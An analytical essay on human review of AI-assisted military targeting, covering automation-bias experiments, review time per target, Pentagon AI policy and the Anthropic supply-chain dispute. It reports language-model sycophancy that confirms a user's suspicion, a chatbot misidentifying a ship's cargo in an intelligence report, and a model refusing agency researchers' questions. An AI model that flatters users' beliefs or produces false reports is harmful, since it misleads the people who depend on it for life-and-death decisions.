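Trusting automated systems too much and trusting them too little have both contributed to deaths. The Patriot missile accidents of 2003 killed three people, and Horowitz and Kahn (2023), in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, trace them partly to an established practice of leaving the system on its automated settings. In 1988 the American cruiser USS Vincennes shot down Iran Air Flight 655 over the Persian Gulf, killing all 290 people on board. Kahn and colleagues write that the ship's Aegis combat system had correctly identified the plane as a civilian airliner,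 but the crew, under extreme stress, rejected this and relied on their own mistaken judgement.

The crew of the Vincennes made the final decision, so human approval is no protection by itself. Reviewers taught only to distrust software may dismiss a correct warning that a building is a school.

### The experiment in nine countries

Horowitz and Kahn measured how often advice changes people's minds. They tested 9,000 adults, about 1,000 each in the United States, Russia, China, France, Australia, Japan, South Korea, Sweden and Britain. The samples were representative, except that those in Russia and China covered only city dwellers. The experiment went like this:

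1. Participants learned to tell their own country's military aircraft from an adversary's by features such as the shape of the wings and tail.
2. They did five practice rounds with no time limit and found out after each one whether they were right.
3. In each of ten test rounds, they had ten or seven seconds to identify a plane whose features were partly or fully hidden.
4. In most rounds they then received advice, supposedly from an AI algorithm or a human analyst. The researchers described the adviser as either extensively tested and trained or still in testing and training, and chose at random whether the advice was right.
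5. Participants kept their answer or changed it. In about one round in nine they got no advice and no chance to change.

Participants changed their answer in 23 percent of the rounds with advice. They did so most often when the adviser was a well-trained human. When the adviser was still in training, they were more willing to follow an AI than a human. Participants who got every practice round wrong changed their answer after AI advice more than 25 percent of the time, compared with 18 percent for those with a perfect score.

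Knowledge of AI had a less obvious effect. Horowitz and Kahn combined each person's knowledge of, familiarity with and experience of AI into one index. Their model predicts that people at the bottom of the index change their answer after AI advice 20 percent of the time, compared with 25 percent for people with some background and 16 percent for people at the top. Horowitz and Kahn think that people with some background know enough to trust AI but too little to see its limits. This is plausible, but the estimate for the top of the index rests on few people, since only 25 of the 9,016 participants answered both quiz questions about AI fully correctly.

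Some of the advice was right, so changing an answer was not always a mistake. Horowitz and Kahn measured accuracy by looking at cases where AI advice had turned a wrong answer into a right one or the reverse. Among people who had done badly during practice, about half of these changes were improvements for those with little background in AI, compared with nearly 70 percent for those with a lot. So a background in AI seems to have helped weak performers choose which advice to take.

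Most participants were poor at the task. The average practice score was 2.65 out of five, or 53 percent, when guessing would give 50 percent. Someone who is nearly guessing has good reason to defer to a well-tested adviser, but an experienced analyst has much less, so the 23 percent figure is weak evidence of how often analysts would defer.

### West Point cadets and the public

Kahn and colleagues ran the same experiment in May 2025 at West Point, the US Army's officer academy. They offered 529 cadets in a compulsory course a tiny amount of course credit to take part, and 236 completed the experiment. They compared the cadets with the 702 people from the earlier survey who were 25 or younger and had attended university.

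| Result | Public | Cadets |
|---|---|---|
| Practice rounds right | 52% | 77% |
| Changed answer after advice (summary statistics) | 23% | 14% |
| Changed answer (main results and chart) | 11.6% | 6.5% |
| Followed wrong AI advice, out of all easier rounds with AI advice | 9.0% | 3.9% |
| Followed wrong AI advice, out of the easier rounds where the AI was wrong (adjusted) | 18.2% | 8.3% |
| Kept their answer when the AI was right, out of all easier rounds with AI advice | 45.1% | 44.4% |

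Kahn and colleagues don't explain why one pair of figures for changed answers is about half as large as the other. The higher pair comes from the tables that describe each sample and covers every round with advice, while the lower pair comes from the comparison of different kinds of adviser. But in both pairs, cadets changed their answers roughly 40 percent less often than the public.

The two sets of figures for wrong advice differ partly because the lower set counts mistakes as a share of all rounds, while the higher set counts them as a share of the rounds in which the AI was wrong, which were about half the total. The higher set also adjusts for age, sex, practice score, and knowledge of and attitudes to AI. By either measure, wrong advice misled cadets less than half as often as it misled the public. By the lower set, cadets changed their answer 8.5 percent of the time for a well-tested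 adviser and 4.6 percent for one still in testing, while the public hardly distinguished between the two.

Kahn and colleagues treat the last row of the table as algorithm aversion, and conclude that it was equally common in both groups and far more common than automation bias. The figures only weakly support this. If the AI was right in about half the rounds, 45 percent of all rounds means people kept their answer in about nine out of ten of the rounds where the AI was right. The cadets did too well in practice for people to have been wrong at first in nearly all of those rounds, so many must already have had the right answer and had nothing to change. Kahn and colleagues acknowledge that their measure can't separate distrust of the AI from confidence in one's first answer.

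The encouraging finding on automation bias is more solid, but it comes from cadets taking a survey and may not hold in a targeting cell. Cadets followed wrong AI advice in only 20 of the rounds counted, so the exact rate is uncertain. The public also took the survey earlier, in 2022, before chatbots were in wide use, which complicates the comparison. The cadets' training may explain why they did better, but the experiment can't show this.

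Real targeting differs from the experiment in ways that probably make automation bias worse. Participants gave their own answer before they saw any advice, whereas a targeter often sees the software's recommendation first. The advice was also right only about half the time. Earlier research cited by Kahn and colleagues found that people make more automation bias errors when an aid is consistently very accurate, so a targeter who has seen 500 good recommendations may be less alert to the next one than the cadets were. The experiment also did not test missing alarms. Even well-trained staff may make mistakes if standing orders direct them to trust the software more than they should.

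### Eighty-six seconds per target

American forces struck 1,000 targets on the first day of the war with Iran. One person approving them all would have had about 86 seconds for each, according to War on the Rocks. With 20 people on duty at all times, each person would have had about 29 minutes per target. With 20 people split between two 12-hour shifts, each would have had about 14 minutes per target.

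Nobody has published how long the real checks took. Staff had prepared the first day's list beforehand, which gave them more time than this, and Katrina Manson points out in Hendrix (2026), in *Project Maven and the Age of AI Warfare*, that the number of targets need not be due to AI. But a reviewer has the same problem whether software or clerks produced the list. The minutes below are invented, and a force should replace them with its own timings:

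| Check | Minutes |
|---|---|
| Read who first identified the target, and on what evidence | 3 |
| Look at a recent picture of the site | 3 |
| Find a second source that doesn't depend on the first | 6 |
| Check the no-strike list and the surroundings | 3 |
| Ask whether another weapon, hour or angle would spare civilians | 4 |
| Weigh the expected civilian harm against the military advantage | 3 |
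| Write down the decision and the reasons | 2 |

The total is 24 minutes, which just fits into 29. A reviewer with 14 minutes would run out of time while checking the surroundings, before considering how to spare anyone, and one with 86 seconds would get about halfway through the first row.

These checks also don't cover whether a lawful strike is wise. In British targeting, according to War on the Rocks, a legal adviser says whether forces could lawfully strike and a policy adviser says whether they should. A three-minute database search can't settle the second question in the article's hypothetical case, where killing a commander would be lawful but would almost certainly end secret ceasefire talks.

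For a planned campaign, the time shortage is mostly a staffing problem. Checking 1,000 targets for 24 minutes each takes 400 hours, which 34 people could do in one 12-hour shift. A force that can strike 1,000 targets in a day can probably find 34 reviewers, if it has trained them. Finding more commanders with the authority to approve targets is harder. One commander could concentrate on the doubtful cases. If staff marked 50 of the 1,000 as doubtful, the commander would have about 14 minutes for each in a 12-hour day, but would depend on the staff to mark the right 50.

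Approvers have less choice about how long to take when targets appear during the fighting, because those targets may soon move. At the rate in Iran, one approver would have about 14 minutes per target if targets arrived evenly, which they don't. CBS News' *AI warfare is here* (2026) describes an American exercise in Morocco in which staff using Maven took three minutes to make a decision that an officer said might have taken two or three hours five years earlier. A person approved the target, but the officer didn't say what that person checked.

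### Clicking "accept"

The best-known example of approval as a formality is Manson's account of an artillery targeter clicking "accept, accept, accept". Manson argues more broadly in GZERO Media that the military can truthfully say commanders make the final call even as the ability to cross-check what reaches them declines. Oliverio reported that witnesses at a September 2026 hearing in Washington also said human approval may not be enough to give people control.

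Three acceptances in a row prove little, though. If 95 percent of a system's recommendations are right, even a perfect reviewer will accept 20 in a row more than a third of the time. It is more worrying that the targeter had little idea why the software had flagged each target. Reviewers who can't see the reasons can't tell wrong recommendations from right ones, however long they spend on them. This is one person's account to a reporter, so it shows that the habit exists but not how common it is.

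### Proportionality and the pull of a number

Proportionality is a matter of judgement, unlike the factual question of whether a building is a school. Some lawyers argue that machine recommendations weaken that judgement even when the software makes no factual mistake.

One reason is anchoring, the tendency to stay close to the first number a person sees. Suppose the software estimates four civilian deaths and the commander then learns that a wedding is under way next door. The commander may raise the estimate to eight when 60 would be more accurate. The software's estimate may also leave out harm that is hard to model, such as a second explosion in a fuel store.

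Another danger is that officers treat a limit on expected civilian deaths as permission for any strike below it. American forces used to require higher-level approval for strikes expected to kill more than a set number of civilians, a practice they had dropped from official doctrine by 2018. The number was meant to determine who made the decision and had no bearing on whether the deaths were lawful, but a strike below it could easily seem already approved. One officer said that attacking junior militants in Gaza became much harder when the Israeli army lowered its limit. The change should have mattered less if officers had been judging each strike individually.

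Software can also narrow the options a commander considers. The law requires an attacker to take precautions before weighing the remaining harm, so the commander should first ask, for example, whether the street would be empty by evening. A screen that shows one target, one weapon and one estimate encourages the commander to approve or reject that strike without considering alternatives. War on the Rocks calls a version of this problem the "triage trap", in which AI-enabled work determines which options a commander sees.

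One defence of the software is that armed forces estimated civilian deaths with formulas long before they had AI, and that people set the Israeli and American limits. Without an estimate, a commander may assume that no civilians are present. A written estimate can also be checked against the actual harm afterwards much more easily than an intuition can. The objection to limits is therefore stronger than the objection to estimates.

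The aircraft experiments tested only identification, so they don't show whether an estimate of deaths anchors officers' decisions. Researchers could test this directly by giving officers the same strike file with an estimate of two deaths, an estimate of 20 or no estimate, then giving them all the same new facts and comparing their decisions. Until someone does, anchoring is plausible but unproven for military AI. A simple precaution would be to have the commander write down what the strike would achieve, and what the alternatives are, before seeing the estimate.

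### Asking software to confirm a suspicion

Andrew Moore, Central Command's first AI adviser, has warned that users may ask an AI to confirm a suspicion instead of testing it. In his hypothetical example, someone suspects a house in a civilian area and thinks a black pickup parked nearby may have a military connection. They ask the AI to find evidence for this, and within seconds it returns 15,000 items that seem to support the suspicion, though the house may still be the wrong one. The Young Journalists Club, which reported the warning, is an Iranian state-run outlet with an obvious interest in American failings, but readers can judge the example's logic without trusting the outlet.

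This can happen without the software inventing anything, if it does what it was asked and leaves out whatever doesn't fit. Language models add to the problem because they tend to agree with the user. Manson says the American military knows about this sycophancy but can't yet adequately fix it.

Many of the 15,000 items may add no confirmation, because they repeat one informant's claim or are sightings of different black pickups on a busy road. A reviewer also cannot read them all, since even one second per item would take more than four hours.

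The user can check whether the items are evidence about the suspected house by running the same search on ten randomly chosen houses in the same town. If each search returns about 15,000 items, they aren't. If each returns about 50, the suspected house may warrant investigation, and the next step is to trace its items to their original sources. A second analyst should also search for signs that the house is civilian, without knowing what the first analyst found.

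### What the saved time can buy

Moore doesn't conclude that forces should give up the tools. The same outlet reports that he told Federal News Network in October that AI's speed should give people more time for judgement rather than replace it.

Much of the time that technology saves was never spent on judgement. Keith Alexander, a former director of the National Security Agency, recalled that in Iraq intercepted intelligence once took 16 hours to reach the people who needed it to find a target. A redesigned system cut this to about a minute, according to MeriTalk (2026). Presumably nobody was thinking about the target for most of those 16 hours, so civilians lost no protection when that time was cut. The two or three hours saved in the Morocco exercise are harder to judge. Losing them matters little if they were spent waiting for pictures, but a great deal if a lawyer used to read the file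 in that time. A buyer should ask what people were doing in the time the software saves.

AI might improve the review itself. War on the Rocks suggests using it as a permanent "red team" that tests each recommendation against legal, ethical and strategic objections. According to the article, however, questioning a machine's reasoning can use up the time the machine saves. This questioning should take less time if the software links each objection to a picture or report that the reviewer can open.

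An incident during the Iran war shows how valuable a late check can be. Lillis and Cohen (2026), in *US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report*, revealed that a report circulating across the American military had claimed a Chinese ship in the Middle East was carrying parts for a nuclear weapons programme. Forces prepared to board the ship, and aircraft were already in the air. Just before the operation, an analyst at Special Operations Command checked the underlying work and found that a chatbot had misidentified the cargo, according to Townhall's *A False Intelligence Report Nearly Started a War With China* (2026). One source told CNN that the report had "almost started a war".

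A human analyst wrote the false report, although Townhall takes the episode as proof that human judgement is indispensable. The Moderate Voice's *A False AI Report Nearly Started a War With China* explains that the analyst asked a chatbot about intelligence on the ship's manifest, then used AI again to put the answer into the standard intelligence report format. The second step probably made the mistake harder to notice, because the result looked like any other report. The people who prepared the boarding apparently relied on that report, while the analyst who stopped the boarding checked the material behind it. Nobody has said how many other AI-assisted reports went out that spring without such a check.

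### Signs that a review is real

An official can look for five signs, though the evidence behind them is uneven:

| Sign | What to ask for | Evidence that it helps |
|---|---|---|
| Enough time per target | The shortest checks as well as the average | Some. People changed their answers more in the harder aircraft rounds, but those rounds combined less time with a worse view |
| Rejections | The share of recommendations refused, and why | No direct evidence, and easy to misread |
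| Independent sources | What the reviewer opened that the software had not produced | The best of the five, from research on automation bias and the case of the Chinese ship |
| Authority to stop | The last time a junior reviewer halted a strike, and what happened to that person | Individual cases only |
| Practice with known errors | The share of planted errors that reviewers catch | Indirect. Better practice scores went with less reliance on advice, and trained cadets did better than the public |

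Kahn and colleagues cite a research review that found the best designs against automation bias make people engage critically with the output and verify it themselves. Explanations that are too simple or too demanding can increase misplaced trust, so the software's written explanation of why it chose a target is a poor substitute for the original picture. Alexander expects engineers to get rid of hallucinations eventually, but thinks bad data will always be a problem and that trained people are the best way to detect it.

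An exercise can test whether people are able to use the authority that a procedure gives them. The organisers could ask a junior officer to object to a target that a general wants, without warning the rest of the staff, and see whether work on the target stops.

Rejection rates need the most careful interpretation. Suppose software recommends 1,000 targets, 50 of them wrong. A careful reviewer rejects 40 of the wrong ones and 20 correct ones by mistake. A bored reviewer who knows someone is counting rejections rejects 60 at random, including about three of the wrong ones. Both have a rejection rate of 6 percent, but the careful reviewer leaves ten wrong targets on the list and the bored one leaves about 47.

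A supervisor could tell careful reviewers from bored ones by planting known errors. If the supervisor adds 20 false targets to the queue, a careful reviewer should catch about 16 and a bored one about one. The force also needs to log which recommendations came from software, or nobody can work out how often people reject them. The Pentagon apparently had no such log for its 2024 strikes in Iraq, based on its answer in Tech Policy Press.

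The system must block every planted target from reaching a weapon, even if the reviewer approves it. The supervisor should also plant some sound recommendations that look odd and some correct warnings about civilians. Otherwise a reviewer who distrusts everything the software produces would get a perfect score.

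## Rules on military use of AI

Rules on military AI can reduce civilian harm by lowering the number of strikes, lowering the error rate or improving human review. Israel's limit on expected civilian deaths, for example, affected the number of strikes. A duty to test detectors on pictures of ambulances would affect the error rate, and a minimum checking time would affect review. A rule could also require commanders to test reviewers with planted false targets, a practice they may otherwise drop when operations speed up. Much of the public argument is about rules that would have changed little in Gaza or Iran because they apply only to autonomous weapons.

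### US policy on autonomous weapons

The main American rule is Directive 3000.09, which the Pentagon issued in 2012 and revised in 2023. It covers autonomous weapons and semi-autonomous ones, which attack only targets that a person has selected. The directive requires both kinds to be designed so that the people in charge can exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment" over the use of force. According to a Department of War summary, a weapon must also have performed well under realistic conditions, and its users must follow the law of war. Senior officials must give some autonomous weapons an extra review before development and again before troops receive them, according to DoD ManTech, the Pentagon's manufacturing technology programme.

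The testing requirement should lower the error rate. The phrase about human judgment is weaker, because "appropriate" could mean approving every attack or only deciding where a weapon may operate. Human Rights Watch (2023) criticised the Pentagon for leaving such ambiguities in the revised text. A defender of the wording could answer that a ship under missile attack needs different control from a drone over a city, so no single fixed standard would suit both.

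The directive applies only to weapon systems. Software built into a missile may count as part of the weapon, but a separate decision-support platform such as Maven Smart System appears not to be covered. A drone that picks its own targets may therefore need a senior review that isn't required for software that recommends 1,000 targets to human approvers.

A newer version may already have replaced this 2023 policy. *El Pentágono ve un papel más amplio para la IA*, Formosa Deportiva's Spanish version of a Bloomberg story, reports that a presidential memorandum in June 2026 gave the Pentagon 90 days to update its policy on autonomy in weapons. That deadline fell in early September.

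In April 2026 the American military also approved a revision of its targeting doctrine that foresees "systems where AI initiates actions with human monitoring". At present, a person initiates them. NDTV's *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets* reports that the unpublished document also predicts that AI will increase the tempo of operations and that future wars may require completely autonomous systems. The document mentions "serious moral and legal dilemmas" and calls for unambiguous ethical guidelines, but does not supply any.

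The Pentagon replied that a person is always in the loop for critical decisions and that its AI does not select or strike targets by itself. This doesn't contradict the document, which describes the future. But if AI starts initiating attacks, a person whose approval is now required would only be able to veto them. A two-minute distraction that would delay an attack today would then let it go ahead.

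The Pentagon is also preparing an organisation for such weapons, the Autonomous Warfare Command, which Hegseth proposed in the autumn. Vincent (2026) reported on 2 December that officials had set dates for establishing it, in *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*.

### The January 2026 AI strategy

On 9 January 2026, Hegseth signed a strategy that ordered the Department of War (2026) to become an "AI-first" force. Four of its instructions matter most here:

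- The Pentagon's AI office must arrange with suppliers to be able to deploy the newest models within 30 days of their public release.
- A Barrier Removal Board, which meets monthly, may waive requirements that are not in a statute.
- Within 180 days, officials must put "any lawful use" wording into contracts for AI services.
- Decisions on future funding must depend mainly on how much people use a tool and how it affects their missions.

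Hegseth argued that military AI is a race, that American forces can't work with models that are months or years old, and that small teams learn fastest by trying tools in the field. He accepted that speed carries risks, writing that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment". He later said the Pentagon would treat obstacles such as test and evaluation as "operational risks", according to Air University's *War Department SWAT Team Removes Barriers to Efficient AI Development*.

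Removing some of these obstacles was justified. War on the Rocks calls their removal long overdue and reports that a single security authorisation can take 12 to 18 months, by which time the supplier has replaced the model several times. Delay can also harm civilians. If a new model misidentifies half as many targets as the old one, each month spent waiting for authorisation leads to more strikes on the wrong targets.

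But a newer model isn't always safer. In the Vals tests, Anthropic's newer models marked targets in satellite images much more often than an earlier one. Testers need to find changes like this before a model reaches a targeting team, and 30 days is enough time if they are ready. If a model makes no mistakes on 300 representative cases, testers can be about 95 percent confident that its error rate is below 1 percent. Software can run 300 cases in an afternoon, but collecting them and agreeing on the right answers takes much longer, so testers need to do that before the model arrives.

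The Pentagon's AI strategy gives offices little reason to check models for harmful errors. Hegseth asked for monthly figures on how fast offices deploy AI, but the unclassified text sets no measure of errors or civilian harm. A team that spends three weeks finding that a model mistakes ambulances for military vehicles will look slow, unless someone counts the finding as an effect on the mission. According to War on the Rocks, the Pentagon also missed its July deadline for demonstrating its priority AI projects, so there is little public evidence of what the extra speed has achieved.

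### Who checks the software

The Pentagon has few people to do this checking. The Government Accountability Office (GAO) reported on 14 October 2026 that the Pentagon's Responsible AI Division had filled only three of its ten authorised posts as of February. Military Times' *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department’s ambitions* (2026) adds that 29 of the 64 efforts in the department's responsible-AI plan were incomplete in April, and that its working council on responsible AI did not meet from late 2024 until August 2025.

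With more than 300 AI projects under way, three people could give each one about two working days a year, and ten people could give each about a week. The division mostly writes guidance and helps other offices, so it would not inspect every project, but these estimates give a rough idea of how few staff it has for its workload.

GAO also surveyed officials from ten parts of the Pentagon about one AI project each. According to KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026), an NPR story, six said their teams had identified risks in using the system in operations, which may be a good sign because careful teams look for risks. It is more worrying that four said their projects' requirements did not follow the Pentagon's responsible-AI principles, and that three did not know whether anyone would monitor the system continuously after deployment.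 A detector can become much less reliable as a campaign goes on, so those three projects could go wrong without anyone noticing. However, ten projects, some at an early stage, can't represent all 300.

The principles come from a 2021 memo, which is not a binding instruction, according to Alissa Czyz, who directed the review. The Pentagon accepted GAO's recommendations to address the staffing shortage and give the council a charter, according to ExecutiveGov's *GAO Urges Pentagon to Fix Responsible AI Council, Staffing*. But officials had told the auditors they were unlikely to fill the posts while the office was being reorganised.

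War on the Rocks reports that Hegseth also cut the staff of the Pentagon's independent operational test office roughly in half in May 2025, and that the office has since dropped nearly 100 programmes from its oversight list. The June 2026 presidential memorandum made reliable and controllable AI one of its four aims, but named no office to check whether systems meet that aim and provided no money.

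### Does the buying process require proof of human oversight?

An understaffed office matters less if every programme has to prove that its software is safe before it can proceed. Lugo and Davis (2026), in *Is US Defense Acquisition Ready to Acquire AI-Enabled Capabilities?*, examined whether the Pentagon's main process for buying software requires this. They imagined a programme that combines camera images, radar and intercepted signals to recommend targets to a human operator. Then they worked through the planning documents it would have to produce, and rated the official guidance on each of five subjects as explicit, partial or absent.

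| Subject | Guidance | What is missing |
|---|---|---|
| Data | Partial | Standards for the origin and labelling of training data |
| Testing | Explicit | Little, if the programme finds the separate AI guidance |
| Security and traceability | Partial | A record linking each release to its data and model |
| Updates | Partial | A trigger for retraining or fresh approval |
| Human oversight | Partial | A required oversight plan, or a review the programme must pass |

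For comparison, they did the same for an invented program that plans fuel-efficient flights. The existing guidance was generally good enough for that program, because a planner can check a route against known fuel and weather figures. But an operator who receives a target recommendation has to judge whether the software is working outside the conditions it was built for, and the standard documents don't clearly require anyone to plan for this.

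So a targeting programme can pass through planning without showing that its operators can refuse a recommendation. Lugo and Davis studied an invented case, only one of them did the rating, and they looked only at the planning stage. A good programme manager may add the missing safeguards anyway. The Pentagon could fix the problem fairly easily by requiring every programme to report what share of planted errors its operators catch.

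The documents in the study predate the January strategy. They contained explicit guidance only on testing, and Hegseth has since listed test and evaluation among the "blockers" to eliminate.

### Anthropic and the Pentagon

If the government's own checks are weak, a supplier might set limits instead. Anthropic tried this with its model Claude, and talks with the Pentagon collapsed in the winter of 2025–26. The Pentagon wanted access for all lawful purposes. Anthropic would not allow fully autonomous weapons or mass domestic surveillance, according to Freedom Bunker's *“Definitely” A Supply Chain Risk* (2026).

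These limits allowed AI-assisted targeting. Claude reportedly helped rank targets in Maven during the Iran war, after the talks had failed. Even if the Pentagon had fully accepted both limits, this work could have continued with the same number of strikes and the same human review.

Emil Michael, the Pentagon's technology chief, told CNBC on 20 November that Anthropic's terms also rule out battlefield management and weapons development. This is hard to reconcile with Claude's use in Maven, unless the company's ordinary terms were stricter than its arrangement with the government. That seems possible, because Anthropic said the target-marking in the Vals tests broke its rules.

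The Pentagon argues that the law should determine how the military may use software it has bought, without additional rules from the company that sold it. It also fears that people could die if a model refused a request during an operation. Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War's Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026), a law firm's summary, reports that the government showed that Claude had refused to answer researchers' questions at one agency. Anthropic had also objected that a possible operation would violate its terms.

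Anthropic argues that today's models aren't reliable enough for fully autonomous weapons and that the government punished it for refusing Pentagon demands. Varona (2026), in *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*, reports Anthropic's warning that other American companies could face the same treatment if they refuse. War on the Rocks sees problems in leaving decisions about military use to private companies, but argues that the Pentagon weakens its claim to make those decisions alone when it can't properly test what it buys.

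In March the Pentagon declared Anthropic a "supply chain risk" under two different laws, and the courts have split:

- On 27 August, a federal court in California struck down one designation. That law concerns sabotage by an adversary, and the judge also found that the government had unconstitutionally retaliated against Anthropic for its public statements.
- On 25 September, an appeals court in Washington upheld the other by two votes to one. That law covers risks from "any person", and the majority held that it doesn't require hostile intent.

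The California injunction still stands, but the Pentagon can exclude Anthropic's products under the second law, as Mondaq's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Exclusion Of Anthropic From DOW Supply Chain Under FASCSA* explains. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026) notes two weaknesses in the government's case. The government dropped its claim that Anthropic could manipulate the government version of Claude after deployment, and Anthropic had resolved the refusals that the court cited.

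Anthropic asked the full appeals court in October to rehear the case, and the government opposed the request on 18 November, according to Foretek (2026), in *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*. Two days later, Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, predicted that the court would probably agree, because since 2018 it has reversed three major rulings that had favoured the government. Vincent (2026), in *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*, reported that the Pentagon planned to move all its classified AI work off Anthropic's models by that month. Michael said in November that the Pentagon was not using Claude for "war activities".

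Military buyers have reason to fear that a model will refuse a task in mid-operation, but better testing could address much of that fear. A buyer can test any model on the tasks it will be given, record which ones it refuses, and settle the disputed cases before a war. One supplier's usage limits also cannot protect civilians for long when other suppliers offer the same service. In May the Pentagon raised the number of companies cleared to supply AI on its most secret networks from one to eight.

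OpenAI, a rival supplier, has limits similar to Anthropic's. Broadband Breakfast's *Pentagon Hand Caroline Zier Now Leads OpenAI's Limits on Military Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports that OpenAI's Pentagon contracts exclude mass domestic surveillance, directing autonomous weapons and "high-stakes automated decisions". It is unclear from the public wording how these limits fit with the Pentagon's demand for "any lawful use", or with the June memorandum, which ordered an end to contracts with companies that restrict what the military can do. OpenAI also believes companies should inform such decisions but not make them alone, and supports legislation on the riskiest military uses.

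### Congress, the United Nations and Britain

Legislation would have a clear advantage over a Pentagon policy because the Barrier Removal Board can't waive it. According to *Civilian Protection in the Age of Military AI* (Wilbanks and Chappell, 2026), senators were working on measures to regulate and restrict military AI in July 2026, but the proposals still left important gaps in protection for civilians. GAO has separately asked Congress to consider ordering the Pentagon to carry out older recommendations on its AI workforce.

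A law needs staff and money to work. Congress had already required a policy on civilian harm when the Pentagon cut most of the people who carried it out. A bill that requires a person to approve each strike would change little if that person has only 86 seconds to check it. The bill would do more for civilians if it required the Pentagon to record which strikes used AI, how long each check took and who was harmed.

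Public opinion may push lawmakers to focus on restricting autonomous weapons. *Beyond Killer Robots* (Jungherr, Schlude and Rauchfleisch, 2026) surveyed 9,000 people in nine countries, including the United States and Britain, about six military uses of AI. The uses differed in whether the AI was involved in killing and how much it did by itself. Fully autonomous lethal force had the least support in every country, while people broadly tolerated the other uses. A politician can therefore win more support by opposing fully autonomous weapons than by regulating AI that recommends targets.

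The UN talks also focus on lethal autonomous weapons, so a treaty based on them might not cover software like Lavender and Maven. The Washington think tank CNAS (2023) notes that "appropriate levels of human judgment" has been central to the American position in the talks. The main talks take place under a convention whose members decide by consensus, so they can't adopt a stricter standard if the United States objects.

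Since 2022, Britain's published policy has called for "context-appropriate human involvement" in weapons that select and attack targets, wording about as flexible as the American policy's. In *Britain's military AI revolution*, Overton (2026) warns that the country is adopting military AI faster while relying on private contractors, secrecy and weak safeguards. Overton writes for Action on Armed Violence, a charity that records the harm done by explosive weapons. In a later article, *Autonomous military targeting*, Overton (2026) criticises plans for autonomous targeting and the Ministry of Defence's failure to record civilian harm. The lack of records may be the more basic problem, because ministers can't tell whether any safeguard works without them.

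### Do strict rules cost lives?

Supporters of speed argue that delay gets people killed. Suppose a force finds 100 suspected rocket launchers, of which ten are civilian lorries with three people in each. If it strikes at once, it kills 30 civilians. A new rule requires another 20 minutes of checking, which identifies eight of the lorries and saves 24 people. But in those 20 minutes, 15 real launchers move away and fire, killing two people each, so the delay leads to 30 deaths. The rule reduces total deaths only if fewer than 12 launchers escape and fire.

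The same rule does far less harm when the target is a building, which will still be there in 20 minutes. Of the 13,000 targets that American forces struck in Iran, roughly 9,000 had not appeared during the fighting, and for most of those a longer check would probably have led to few deaths. Rule-makers can therefore require full checks by default and allow shorter ones for targets that are about to move or fire. They should also require a recorded reason for each shorter check, or hurried teams will soon label targets urgent when they are not.

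Others reply that accuracy serves military aims too. Owen Daniels of Georgetown's Center for Security and Emerging Technology told Military Times that responsible AI should be considered the same as "operationally effective AI". War on the Rocks argues that commanders are more willing to use tools that have passed a test they trust. Former CIA director Leon Panetta and other former security officials have also argued in court that Anthropic's position strengthens America's lead in AI (Foretek, 2026, *Catholic Scholars, Ex-Nat'l Security Officials Back Anthropic*).

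This reply is convincing about misidentification. If 4 percent of 340 strikes a day hit the wrong target, a force wastes about 14 strikes daily, which matters when bombs and aircraft are scarce. The reply is less convincing about incidental harm. A commander who wanted the port at Ras Isa destroyed had no immediate military reason to spare the people working there. Restraint may bring military benefits later, if allies keep sharing intelligence or fewer people join the enemy, but those benefits are hard to measure during a campaign. The legal duty to limit incidental harm applies even when restraint has no military benefit.
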